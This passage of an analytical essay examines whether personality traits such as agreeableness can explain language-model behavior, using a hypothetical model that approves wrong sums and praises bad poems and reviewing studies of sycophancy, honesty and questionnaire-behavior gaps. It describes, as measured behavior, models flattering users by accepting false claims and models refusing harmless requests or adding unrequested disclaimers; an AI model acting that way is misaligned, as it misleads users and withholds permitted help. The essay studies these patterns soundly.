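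Boag could say that charge has a nature of its own that nobody has managed to describe. Maze, whose criticism of "verbal magic" Boag follows here, requires only that such a description be possible in principle. But McCrae and Costa could then say the same about traits, and they do write that "something intrinsic to the person" helps to account for consistent behavior. Alternatively, Boag could say that charge explains nothing and that physicists are only describing how bodies move. Traits would then be no worse than charge in this respect, and the objection to them would lose most of its force.

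Charge is informative because a physicist can measure it by one effect and use it to explain another. Suppose a charged drop of oil of mass *m* hangs still between two metal plates because an electric field of strength *E* pushes it up as hard as gravity pulls it down. Then *qE* = *mg*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so the charge on the drop is *mg*/*E*. The physicist can put this number into the force law and calculate how strongly the drop would repel another charged drop. The measurement didn't involve a second drop, so the charge is not just a redescription of the repulsion.

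Agreeableness has no equivalent of the force law, so nobody can calculate how many bad poems A will praise from its acceptance of 31 out of 40 false statements. The comparison with charge therefore doesn't vindicate trait explanations, but it does show that a property known only by its effects can be used in an explanation, provided that it has several effects and none of them is used to explain itself.

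The third step also doesn't follow from the second, because Boag infers what a tendency is from how people describe it. Suppose a detective says that whoever left the footprints in the flowerbed also broke the window. The detective can so far describe the burglar only by what the burglar did, but the burglar is still a person with a height and a home address who left the footprints, not a relation between boots and mud. Similarly, "he gossips because he tends to gossip" is uninformative, but "tendency" may still refer to a real state of the man. Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition is identical with its causal basis, and Boag's argument requires that it isn't.

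McCrae and Costa make much the same mistake in their argument about brain scans. No microscope would show a tendency to break among the molecules of a glass, but the glass breaks because of how those molecules are arranged. The remark about Martians is a better argument. Like the example of the wine glass and the eggshell, though, it leaves open that the trait is a state in each person, perhaps a different one in different people, which researchers could look for.

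Boag's demand is too strong as he states it, but a weaker version holds. Anyone who explains behavior by a trait needs some evidence of the trait besides that behavior, even if nobody can say what the trait is in itself.

### Three requirements

Psychologists have tried to provide such evidence in three ways. As requirements on an explanation of something a person or a model does, they are:

1. Cross-situational generality. The trait must cover behavior in many different kinds of situation, and the person or model must actually show it in them.
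2. Independent internal identification. Researchers must pick out the state that they call the trait by evidence other than the behavior to be explained, and must show that this state helps to produce the behavior.
3. Predictive surplus. Attributing the trait must yield correct predictions beyond the observations that led someone to attribute it.

Defining a trait as a general tendency avoids circular definition, because approving wrong figures is then one case of a wider tendency that A might have lacked. McCrae and Costa's definition includes this generality by requiring that traits hold up across situations. But generality doesn't prevent reification, because a pattern found across fifty kinds of situation can still be mistaken for a thing that exists apart from the behavior.

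Internal identification deals with circular evidence, and it is the only one of the three replies that also answers the charge of reification. The usual example from psychology is Hans Eysenck's theory of extraversion. Eysenck held that extraverts have a cerebral cortex that is hard to arouse because the ascending reticular activating system, a brainstem network that keeps the cortex alert, is sluggish in them. Such people should therefore seek company and excitement to compensate. Eysenck traced the difference to genes but accepted that the environment also influences behavior. The theory might be wrong, but it isn't circular, because researchers can measure cortical arousal with scalp electrodes, independently of the sociable behavior it is meant to explain.

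Boag accepts that explanations of this form are coherent, but he points out that in Eysenck's theory extraversion still seems to be the cluster of outgoing behavior, and low arousability causes that cluster. Strictly, the man is outgoing because his cortex is hard to arouse, and "because he is extraverted" is either unnecessary or shorthand for this. The distinction would matter more to a philosopher than to an engineer, who would find it useful to know which state of A to change.

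An internal difference meets the requirement only if it causes the behavior. Twenty years of going to parties might make a brain harder to arouse, and the difference would then be a result of the behavior. The number of internal states also matters. *Fundamental Questions in Personality* (Wilt, Condon and colleagues, 2012) defends biological theories such as Eysenck's as a way to look for the causes of traits without treating a statistical factor as a thing. It cites regularities in the behavior of young children and animals as support for biological causes, but says that the exact mechanisms had not yet been determined. *Descriptive, predictive and explanatory personality research* (Mõttus, Wood and colleagues, 2020) reported that psychologists knew of few genetic variants or brain systems that contribute specifically to one broad trait such as extraversion. Eysenck's theory therefore illustrates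 well what would meet the requirement, but it is a poor reason to think that psychologists have met it for the Big Five.

McCrae and Costa could not use this reply without changing their position, given what they say about brain scans. Their own defense depends on predictive surplus, which remedies circular evidence. Suppose the engineer writes down, before trying any poems, a prediction that A will praise bad ones more often than B. If the prediction holds, the case for A's agreeableness no longer depends on the budget reply. A failed prediction would show the engineer that the trait explanation was wrong or at least too broad.

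Correct predictions alone do not stop a definition from being circular, since even "A tends to approve wrong figures" correctly predicts more approvals. The longevity example shows that they also do not settle whether a trait has been reified. And a correct prediction can depend little on the trait, as when someone predicts that A will approve the next wrong product because it approved the last ten.

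### Using traits only to describe

Some psychologists avoid the objection by never offering traits as causes. Mõttus and colleagues define a trait as a descriptive dimension for any fairly stable psychological difference between people, however broad or narrow. They treat description, prediction and explanation as separate goals that may call for different methods. Boag does not object to this use of traits and considers description a necessary part of science.

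Mõttus and colleagues think that the Big Five often fall short even as descriptions, because they average away too much detail. Their model of personality is a hierarchy, with broad traits at the top and very specific ones, which they call "nuances", at the bottom. By one estimate they cite, the broad traits and their main subdivisions account for less than half of the reliable variation in answers to a typical Big Five questionnaire item, and nuances account for the rest.

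Scale averages can hide differences between age groups. On the assertiveness scale of a widely used inventory, older people scored higher than younger people on taking charge of a situation but lower on making other people do things. On a scale for achievement striving, scores for working hard rose with age, while scores for wanting success fell. In one analysis, single items carried over 40 percent more information about age than the subdivisions of the five broad traits did, and more than twice as much as the traits themselves.

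Mõttus and colleagues suspect that broad traits may not have separate, identifiable causes, because people can arrive at the same score by many routes. If so, the best available explanation of a high score would be a narrative that brings together many descriptive findings. They think researchers are more likely to find individual causes by studying specific behavior in specific contexts.

A developer who took this approach to model A would publish how often it accepted false dates, approved wrong arithmetic and praised bad poems, along with the prompts used for each, and would not claim that agreeableness caused any of it. Such a report can't be circular, because it doesn't explain the behavior. It might also reveal changes that a single agreeableness score would hide. For example, if a new version of A corrected more arithmetic errors but praised more bad poems, the average could stay the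 same. An engineer who wanted to stop A from approving wrong arithmetic would know where it happens, but would have to look elsewhere for the cause.

### Behaviors that cause one another

In 2012, Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, questioned whether traits are underlying causes of behavior. On the usual view, people who say they like parties also tend to say they like people because extraversion causes both answers. Cramer and colleagues propose instead that feelings, thoughts and behaviors affect one another directly. In the example from their subtitle, you can't like parties if you don't like people. A trait emerges from these connections, much as a flock emerges from birds adjusting to their neighbors, so anyone who accepts this view would not look for a separate trait behind them.

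If they are right, "she goes to parties because she is extraverted" is false if it means that extraversion is a common cause of her behavior. "She goes to parties because she likes people" may be true, and it isn't circular, because someone can like people and still stay at home.

Part of their evidence was that a simple statistical model of five hidden causes fits questionnaire data badly. A critic on the psychology blog Replication Index objects that the simple model was never plausible, because it assumes that each questionnaire item reflects only one trait. The item "I feel at ease with people", for example, reflects anxiety as well as extraversion. The critic fitted a more flexible model to Canadians' answers to a 100-item questionnaire, taken from an online dataset of 369,151 people. This model allowed items to reflect more than one trait and added two factors for response biases, one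 for agreeing with items regardless of content and one for describing oneself favorably. With 78 of the items, it recovered the five traits and fitted closely, with an error of 0.017 on a measure where anything below about 0.05 is usually considered good.

The fit is that close partly because the critic tuned the model, adding connections where the data supported them. The critic kept the larger American sample for checking the result. Even so, the analysis means that bad fit is no longer a reason to think the five traits don't exist. It doesn't show that the traits are causes, because behaviors that reinforce one another can produce the same correlations as a single hidden cause. Denny Borsboom, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, helped develop a model in 2017 that allows for both common causes and direct connections.

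Wilt and colleagues also object that Cramer and colleagues considered genes as possible causes of traits but overlooked the biological systems between genes and behavior, where Eysenck had looked for causes. They add that Cramer and colleagues lacked the statistical methods to test their networks against the alternative, although the two approaches sometimes lead to different expectations. In the network diagrams, for instance, items for extraversion lie close to items for agreeableness, whereas standard analyses usually group extraversion with openness.

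The surest way to tell whether behaviors affect each other directly or share a common cause is to change one and see what happens to the others. If someone comes to like people and then starts going to parties, and nothing else changes, that favors a direct connection. If a drug that alters arousal changes both at once, a common cause looks more likely.

For a language model, the network view is most plausible within a single conversation. After A approves 398, that approval becomes part of the text it receives for the next reply. It may then defend the figure partly because it has already endorsed it, so that one agreeable reply leads to another. An engineer could test this by removing the first approval from the conversation.

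A model's reply in one conversation can't affect its reply in a separate one unless a program carries text between them. If A approves wrong sums for one user and praises bad poems for another, neither reply caused the other. Any link between them must come from something the conversations share, such as the weights or a hidden instruction. This gives trait explanations an advantage with models that they lack with people, whose behavior one day can always affect their behavior the next. The advantage is limited, because separate features of the weights may produce the two habits. Their common cause would then lie in the training, for example in raters who liked to be praised.

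### Explaining by reasons

*Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* (2015), a conference paper from Lund University, rejects an assumption Boag and Eysenck share, that a trait can explain behavior only if it reduces to something material. It proposes instead that a trait explains an act by showing why a rational being would perform it. The explanation fits the act into a coherent pattern, using what we know of the capacities and reasons that usually go with the person's traits and outlook. When we say a man gave up his seat because he is generous, we mean that he saw someone else's tiredness as a reason to stand. Material causes can still explain how he came to be generous. The pattern must also fit the facts, so an account can make his conduct intelligible and still be wrong.

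Explaining behavior by reasons can be just as empty as explaining it by traits, however. Boag quotes Maze's warning that psychologists can always explain a common behavior by a drive to do it, because the behavior itself will count as evidence of the drive. "A approved 398 because it wanted to approve 398" is no improvement on the trait explanation. In *Personality dynamics, motivation, and the logic of explanation*, Boag (2018) similarly thinks theories that explain personality in terms of changing processes within the person avoid many of the problems with traits but still need a satisfactory account of motivation.

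It is also unclear whether a language model has reasons. If A is only playing a character, the reasons might belong to the character. A reader can explain a lie in a novel by the heroine's pride, and that explanation could help the reader guess what she will do next, but it doesn't explain why the novelist wrote the lie.

An engineer can still get some use from proposed reasons by testing what each one predicts. If A approves 398 because approval pleases the user, it should correct the figure for a user who says he'd be grateful to hear about mistakes. If A approves it because it treats a user's word as evidence, it should be more likely to correct a user who admits to being bad at arithmetic. "Agreeable" covers both possibilities, but running these two extra prompts enough times to allow for chance would help to tell them apart.

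## Testing whether the behavior is consistent across situations

The engineer's extra prompts about grateful users and users who are bad at arithmetic all concern the same budget. If "A is agreeable" means more than "A approves wrong sums", A should also behave agreeably in conversations that contain no sums. This prediction could be false, so it is worth testing.

Gordon Allport, a founder of trait psychology, argued in 1937 that one trait can produce quite different acts in different situations. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) gives the example of agreeableness, which might appear as reassurance in one situation and as compromise in another. Praising a bad poem seems agreeable, but so does telling the poet kindly that it needs work. An engineer should decide which replies count as agreeable before reading them, because deciding afterward makes it easy to find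 agreeableness anywhere.

The philosopher John Doris distinguishes stable behavior from consistent behavior in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of *Lack of Character* (2002). Behavior is stable if it recurs in similar conditions, and consistent if it also appears in widely different ones, including some that discourage it. A approved wrong figures in 150 of 200 budget conversations, which is evidence only of stability. Doris adds that some of the situations must be "diagnostic", meaning that many people would behave differently in them. Nearly every model thanks a user for a compliment, so A's thanks reveal little about A. Approving a wrong figure for a user who had asked it to look for mistakes would reveal more.

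### How consistent people are

Psychologists argued for decades about how consistent people are. In 1928 Hartshorne and May published a large study of cheating and lying among schoolchildren. As Doris recounts, they found that the children behaved inconsistently even across quite similar situations, and concluded that honesty was "a function of the situation". In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence published since and challenged the idea of broad traits. He found that correlations between single behaviors in different situations seldom rose above about .30. A correlation of .30 means that one behavior accounts for only 9 percent of the variance in the other.

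Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person, much as a single question makes a poor exam. If researchers average many acts, the accidents of each occasion tend to cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the mean correlation between pairs of situations and *k* is the number of situations in the average. *R* is the reliability of that average, which is its expected correlation with an average over *k* other situations of the same kind. Suppose *r* is .20. With 4 situations, *R* is .80/1.60, or .50. With 20 situations, it is 4.00/4.80, or .83.

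So Mischel's low correlations and Epstein's high ones can come from the same data. But a reliable average is mainly useful for predicting other averages. Under the formula's assumptions, the correlation between an average over 20 situations and behavior in one new situation is √(.20 × .83), or about .41. Adding more situations cannot raise it above √.20, or about .45. Epstein also did much of his averaging over days, and Mischel and Philip Peake objected in 1982 that this is better evidence of stability over time than of consistency across situations.

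The dispute has since cooled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), many psychologists had abandoned the strong case against traits by the 1980s, and philosophers took it up later. Doris, one of those philosophers, accepts that people differ in lasting ways but thinks the differences are mostly "local", so that a person might reliably help in one situation and reliably fail to help in another that looks much the same.

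### Two models with the same average

A language model can have local traits too. Suppose an engineer tests models C and D in four situations and records how often each goes along with the user.

| Situation | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| The user states a wrong sum | .6 | 1 |
| The user states a false date | .6 | 1 |
| The user shows a bad poem and hopes for praise | .6 | .2 |
| The user disputes a correct answer | .6 | .2 |
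| Average | .6 | .6 |

Both models get an agreeableness score of .6. That score predicts C's behavior well in every row, but it is off by .4 in every row for D. "D accepts users' factual claims" would describe D better. The reliability of the average doesn't reveal this problem. An engineer could rank fifty models by their averages over twenty situations and get a reliability of .83, even if many of the models were like D.

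*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a similar contrast among 25 models playing 38 games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one of these games, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 72 percent of the time in games of this kind and Gemini 3 Pro about 56 percent, so both might be called fairly cooperative. But in the tenth and last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate, Claude still cooperated 57 percent of the time and Gemini never did. Cooperation in the dilemma was also little help in predicting bargaining, since models that cooperated often did not demand a smaller share when dividing a sum of money.

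### What has the trait

Before choosing situations, the engineer has to decide whether "agreeable" describes the weights, the persona in a prompt, or one conversation so far, because each requires a different test. A trait of the weights should appear without any persona prompt and should still have some effect on behavior when the persona changes. A trait of a persona should appear when the engineer gives the same persona prompt to a model with different weights. A trait of a conversation may disappear when the user starts a new one.

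Behavior can differ between models from the same company, and even between copies of the same model running in different software. Affonso found that OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 percent of the time and the later GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent of the time. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to models after telling them that they were at work, in a bar or somewhere else. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points on a scale that goes up to 60. When the same model ran inside AutoGen, a framework for building agents, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several of the locations. These are only questionnaire answers, but it would be misleading to summarize them as "GPT-4o-mini stays conscientious."

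A model's role in the conversation also matters. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) examined 20 patterns of behavior in models that were making first-person decisions, giving advice or carrying out tasks. The patterns were reproducible within each role but differed between roles. A model that takes few risks in its own decisions may therefore recommend a different level of risk to a user. An engineer who tests a model only as an adviser should draw conclusions only about its advice.

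In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) distinguished traits that stay constant through a conversation from traits that copy the conversation so far. They called a trait "stationary" if its score has the same distribution from one stretch of the conversation to the next, and "reflective" if the expected score on new questions equals the score in the preceding text. To test this, they filled the start of a conversation with answers that were harmful or untruthful to varying degrees, then scored the model's next answers.

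GPT-4 gave harmful answers at about the same low rate regardless of the earlier answers in the conversation, whereas davinci, an older OpenAI model, tended to match them. But GPT-4 became less truthful after a long run of untruthful answers, while the weaker models seemed unaffected. Ward and colleagues suggest that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern. If so, a more capable model may be less consistent in this respect, and a trait may look constant only because the test conversations were short.

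This definition makes a trait a score computed from a model's replies, so citing the trait to explain those replies would be circular. But an engineer can still use the definition to decide what to check. If model A approves the wrong answer 146 as the product of 12 and 13 only after it has approved 398, its agreeableness is specific to that conversation.

### Setting up the test

If the claim is about A's weights, the engineer collects twenty situations that have little in common, such as checking a sum, reviewing code, judging a poem and discussing a moral question. At least some should be diagnostic. The engineer then runs A and several other models in all twenty, with several different persona prompts and with none.

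Each situation also needs several prompts, because the wording alone can change the result. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small open models, with five personas and five equivalent wordings of each part of the prompt. In most of the models, rewording the instructions or changing the symbols for the answer options changed the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the question did. Frontier models seem steadier, at least in the positions they take. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), every frontier model kept to a single position on at least 17 of 20 questions when the framing changed.

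Asking more questions doesn't make up for using only one prompt. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that the ranking of models changed with the prompt, and that averaging over prompts could repair a comparison that averaging over more test items could not. That study measured models' internal activations, but the same reasoning applies to replies. If a prompt happens to make A look more agreeable than B, a thousand more sums with the same prompt will repeat the error.

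The engineer can then divide the results into parts. Let *Y* be a model's score on one run in one situation:

*Y* = *μ* + *M* + *S* + *MS* + *e*

Here *μ* is the average score across all models and situations, and *M* is how far the model's own average differs from it. *S* is how far the situation raises or lowers the scores of all models. *MS*, the interaction, is how far a particular model's score in a particular situation differs from what *μ*, *M* and *S* predict. The remainder, *e*, comes from chance and the wording of the prompt. The engineer needs several runs of each model in each situation to tell *MS* apart from *e*.

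For example, models C and D both average .6, so *M* is zero for each. The situations average .8, .8, .4 and .4 across the two models, so *S* is +.2 for the first two and −.2 for the others. With a wrong sum, the expected score from *M* and *S* is therefore .8 for both models, but C scores .6 and D scores 1, so *MS* is −.2 for C and +.2 for D. The total variance of the eight scores is .08, of which half comes from the situations, half from the interaction, and none from a general difference between the models.

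A large *S* is compatible with the claim that A is agreeable, because A could still approve more mistakes than the other models even if every model approved more when the user sounded upset. A large *MS* compared with *M* would cast doubt on the claim. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found an interaction of this kind in a card game with betting. As the stakes rose, Claude and DeepSeek entered fewer hands and bet less aggressively, while Gemini hardly changed. Which model looked cautious could therefore depend on the stakes.

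A small *M* is easy to misread because it can mean that tendencies change from situation to situation or just that individual choices are noisy. In *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025), models played police officers with different personalities and chose what to do in written scenarios. Suppose that in a test like this, the persona accounted for 5 percent of the variance and the scenario for 40 percent, and each officer faced each scenario only once. The remaining 55 percent would mix the interaction between persona and scenario with chance, so we couldn't tell why the figure for personas was low.

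### One personality in four conversations

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, tested whether a prompted personality carries over from one kind of conversation to another. Each prompt described one Big Five trait at a high or low level. For high agreeableness the adjectives were "kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm, trusting, empathetic", and for low agreeableness they included "argumentative" and "hostile". The agent with the prompt then talked to a second agent that had no personality prompt, in four settings:

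- In an ice-breaking chat, it answered casual questions about itself.
- In a negotiation, it was a buyer demanding a refund from a seller, who wanted a bad review removed.
- In a "survival" task, the two agents started with opposite rankings of five artworks to save from a fire and had to agree on one.
- In an empathy task, it responded to someone in distress.

Another language model read the conversations and rated the personality of the agent with the prompt. The ratings generally matched the prompts, but the high and low versions differed more in the ice-breaking chat and the survival task than in the negotiation and the empathy task. The researchers also recorded how often the agents reached agreement in the two tasks that called for it.

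| Trait in the prompt | Negotiation, high | Negotiation, low | Survival task, high | Survival task, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

Agreeableness is the most consistent of the five traits here. The high and low agents both agreed 70 points more often in the survival task than in the negotiation, and the gap between them was 20 points in both tasks, so trait and task did not interact. The neurotic agent agreed less often than the calm one in the negotiation but far more often in the survival task. The explanation "it settled because it is neurotic" might fit the survival task, but it would predict the wrong result in the negotiation.

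These percentages are rough. The paper doesn't give the number of conversations, but every rate is a multiple of 10 percent, so there may have been as few as ten in each condition. With ten, a gap of 20 points would be a difference of two conversations.

The concessions are better evidence, because they measure how far an agent moved as well as whether it settled. By the end of the negotiation, the highly agreeable buyer had given up more than 40 percent of the refund, while the disagreeable buyer stayed below 10 percent for most of the conversation. In the survival task, Han and colleagues added up how many places each artwork had moved from the agent's original ranking. The total reached 6 or 7 for the agreeable agent and stayed below 3 for the disagreeable one. An agent that fully adopted its partner's ranking would have scored 12, so the agreeable agent moved a little more than halfway.

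Han and colleagues interpret the variation as adaptation to context rather than inconsistency. They appeal to Whole Trait Theory, which treats a person's trait as a range of momentary states around a stable average. People do adapt in this way, and a trait needn't produce the same behavior in every situation. But if any variation can count as adaptation, no result could show that a trait doesn't generalize. The interpretation would be more convincing if someone had predicted, before testing, on which tasks each trait would appear weaker or reversed.

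The study also leaves little doubt that the agreeableness came from the prompt. The researchers had included the word "cooperative" in it, and the agent cooperated in two very different tasks. Anyone can test this explanation by deleting the word and rerunning the tasks.

### A test without personas

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested for a general attitude toward risk in six models with no assigned persona. The models flew a simulated drone among obstacles, judged how urgently patients needed care, and invested money. In each task, a model first reported how risky the situation seemed and then chose one of five actions ranging from cautious to bold. The researchers measured how bold its choices were at a given level of reported risk, which distinguishes a model that favors risk from one that fails to notice it.

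Five of the models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement after excluding it, which makes the result look stronger than it is, because they already knew which model was the exception. The agreement is still unlikely to be luck. If every order were equally likely, the chance of five given models ranking in the same order in all three tasks would be 1 in 14,400. Allowing for the choice of which model to drop raises that to at most 1 in 2,400.

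This is better evidence of generality in the weights than any test with a persona prompt. However, it covers only six models, and their order of boldness carried over between tasks, but not a fixed level of boldness. The order didn't carry over for a second measure, how sharply a model's choices changed as the reported risk rose. The tasks also shared a format. A model that tends to pick options near one end of a list could look equally bold in all three, so an engineer repeating the test should vary the order of the options.

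### A wide pattern is still a pattern

If A approves wrong sums, praises bad poems and drops correct answers under pressure, "agreeable" describes more than a single reply. An engineer can estimate A's agreeableness from the situations other than sums, then use that estimate to explain why A approved 398. D's behavior would not support this explanation, because D approves every wrong sum but seldom goes along with users outside matters of fact.

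But calling A generally agreeable still doesn't explain why it goes along with users in twenty kinds of situation. Its consistency across them also doesn't imply a single cause, since separate features of the weights may produce the behavior in different situations.

Doris also raises the possibility that a person behaves consistently because he leads a regular life, meeting the same colleagues in the same office every day. Similarly, the same persona prompt or hidden instruction may come before every conversation with a language model, in which case the twenty situations would be less varied than they look.

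Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, measured how much consistency a persona prompt can produce. They used three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, written in different forums. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) had already scored these posts for personality. After a correction for the noise in so few posts, stable differences between users accounted for only about 1 percent of the variance in the Big Five scores. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 simulate the users from fixed personas. Differences between the simulated users accounted for 91 percent of the variance, and still 80 percent when the prompt also mentioned the context. The 1 percent figure is probably low for people in general, since three forum posts are a small sample of anyone's behavior. But the simulated users all ran on the same weights, so the large differences between them must have come from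 their prompts.

High consistency in a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of a trait in its weights until someone has tested it with a different prompt. The engineer can delete A's hidden instructions and run the twenty situations again. If A now corrects the sums and criticizes the poems, the instructions explain the agreeableness better than the trait does. If A still goes along with users, including under several other personas, the cause is more likely to be in the weights, but the engineer doesn't yet know what that cause is.

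## Testing whether questionnaire scores predict behavior

Suppose model A still goes along with users after the engineer has deleted its hidden instructions. The engineer then wants evidence of A's agreeableness other than its agreeing with people. A questionnaire is an easy way to get some, because its items needn't mention sums. If models with higher scores also approved more wrong figures, the engineer could use A's score to explain its approval of 398 without relying on the approvals themselves.

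Even in people, broad trait scores predict behavior only modestly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that a broad trait rarely correlates above about .20 with a specific behavior, whereas a person's stated intention to do something specific correlates about .47 with doing it. There is therefore little reason to expect a model's agreeableness score to predict its replies closely.

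### When an answer is separate evidence

The questionnaire helps the engineer only if its items ask about something other than the behavior to be explained. Suppose one item is "I tend to accept users' figures without checking them", and A agrees with it. That answer just describes the habit again. It may be evidence that the habit exists, but anyone who cites it as the reason A approves wrong figures is reasoning in a circle, like Howe's factory owner. An item about forgiving people or avoiding quarrels is better, because a model could endorse it and still correct every wrong figure.

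The engineer must also keep the questionnaire answers out of the prompt when measuring the behavior. If A has just rated itself as considerate and kind, that rating may make A less likely to correct the user, whether or not A has any lasting tendency to agree.

### Consistent answers, unrelated behavior

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire to six pretrained models and to the assistants developers had made from them. They asked each item 27 times, once for each combination of three system prompts, three runs and three temperatures (which control how much chance enters the choice of each token). The assistants' Big Five answers varied about 40 percent less than the pretrained models' answers. The assistants' scores also correlated more as people's do. For example, higher conscientiousness went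 with higher self-regulation, and higher neuroticism with lower self-regulation.

The researchers then gave twelve assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, the models chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, at the risk of hitting a bad one.
- In a test of implicit bias, they sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups.
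- In a test of honesty, they rated their confidence in an answer, then rated it again when they saw the same answer a second time.
- In a test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after the user had given the opposite view. The score was how often they switched. Since the dilemmas have no agreed answer, switching isn't an error in the way that approving 398 is.

About 24 percent of the links between a trait score and a task were statistically significant, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. But only 52 percent of the significant links ran in the direction that research on people predicts, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Across all links, significant or not, the largest Qwen model matched the human direction 82 percent of the time and was the only model clearly above chance.

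This is good evidence that the scores don't mean for models what they mean for people, but weaker evidence that they predict nothing. If high agreeableness scores reliably went with less sycophancy, that would count as a failure in the study, though an engineer could still use the scores to choose a model. Much of the analysis also compared settings within one model at a time, to see whether the settings in which it scored higher on a trait were the ones in which it behaved accordingly. The engineer instead wants to know whether A approves more wrong figures than B because A is more agreeable.

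Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared whole models with one another. Earlier work can be criticized for using the Big Five, which may be the wrong vocabulary for chatbots, so Contreras wrote 300 items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

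Factor analysis of the 240 rating items produced five factors, which drew on 100 of them. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Deference means staying within the request and withholding judgment. Guardedness is caution and readiness to refuse. Boldness is being original and opinionated. Verbosity is habitually adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

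To measure behavior, Contreras had the same models respond to 20 ordinary requests, five times each. Three language models rated the 2,500 replies on the five qualities, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Questionnaire and human ratings | Questionnaire and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
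| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so there were real differences between the models, but the questionnaire mostly failed to predict them. The failure was clearest for guardedness, where questionnaire scores had a correlation of −.14 with human ratings. Noise in those ratings would have limited even a perfect questionnaire to about .78. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly less guarded than average on the questionnaire, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

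Verbosity is a partial exception. Its ratings were noisier, so the highest correlation a questionnaire could have achieved was about .56, and the observed .40 is a large part of that. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −.18 to .70, and the verbosity score correlated only .12 with the number of words the models wrote. If the score measures anything, it is probably the padding readers notice rather than length.

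The responsiveness row shows a risk of checking a questionnaire only against a language model acting as judge. Questionnaire scores correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings, but at only .18 with people's ratings of replies from the same models. With the judges' ratings alone, Contreras could have called the questionnaire a success. The difference between the correlations is only just significant (p = .04, uncorrected for multiple tests), and its cause is unknown. One possible explanation is that the judges and the models answering the questionnaire have learned the same idea of what a good assistant sounds like.

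The study tested only 25 models, several of them from the same developer. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of .40 would take about 50. The study therefore can't rule out a modest link for any one factor, but the upper limit of the confidence interval for the average correlation is .18. The noisiness of single acts doesn't explain the result either, since a typical model's score was the average of 37 human ratings.

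### A common cause, or an earlier answer in the prompt

A researcher who finds that scores correlate with behavior still has to find out why. Suppose a model has no lasting tendency to defer to users or not to defer. When asked whether it defers, it answers yes or no at random, then acts consistently with that answer for the rest of the conversation. Over a hundred such conversations, its answers would correlate perfectly with the behavior that followed. The correlation would disappear if the researcher asked the question in one conversation and measured the behavior in another.

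This is priming, in which questionnaire text left in the prompt changes what the model does next. A trait explanation instead requires a common cause, meaning some state of the model that influences both its answers and its behavior. An infection can cause both a rash and a fever, so a doctor who sees the rash has evidence for the cause of the fever. Priming gives the engineer no such evidence. It can't explain why A approved 398, because the user with the budget never gave A a questionnaire.

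Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *The Personality Illusion*, tested 11 models to distinguish between the two possibilities. They reused the card game and the tests of sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, and gave the questionnaire and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones.

Besides the Big Five, the researchers used items based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts what people do from their attitudes, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and, above all, their intentions. The items specified both the task and a policy for carrying it out. One item for the sycophancy test began, "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently when answering moral dilemmas". A matching set covered deferring to the user when uncertain. The prompts did not tell the models to act on their answers.

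Within one conversation, the behavior-specific items predicted the models' behavior about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, with an average correlation of .40 across the card game, sycophancy and honesty. The best Big Five trait for each of those tasks had a correlation of .06 or .07. The table shows how splitting the conversation affected the behavior-specific items' correlations with behavior. Its figures are for intentions, except in the honesty row, which uses attitudes. The last column shows how closely a model's behavior matched between the two arrangements.

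| Task | One conversation | Two conversations | Match in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

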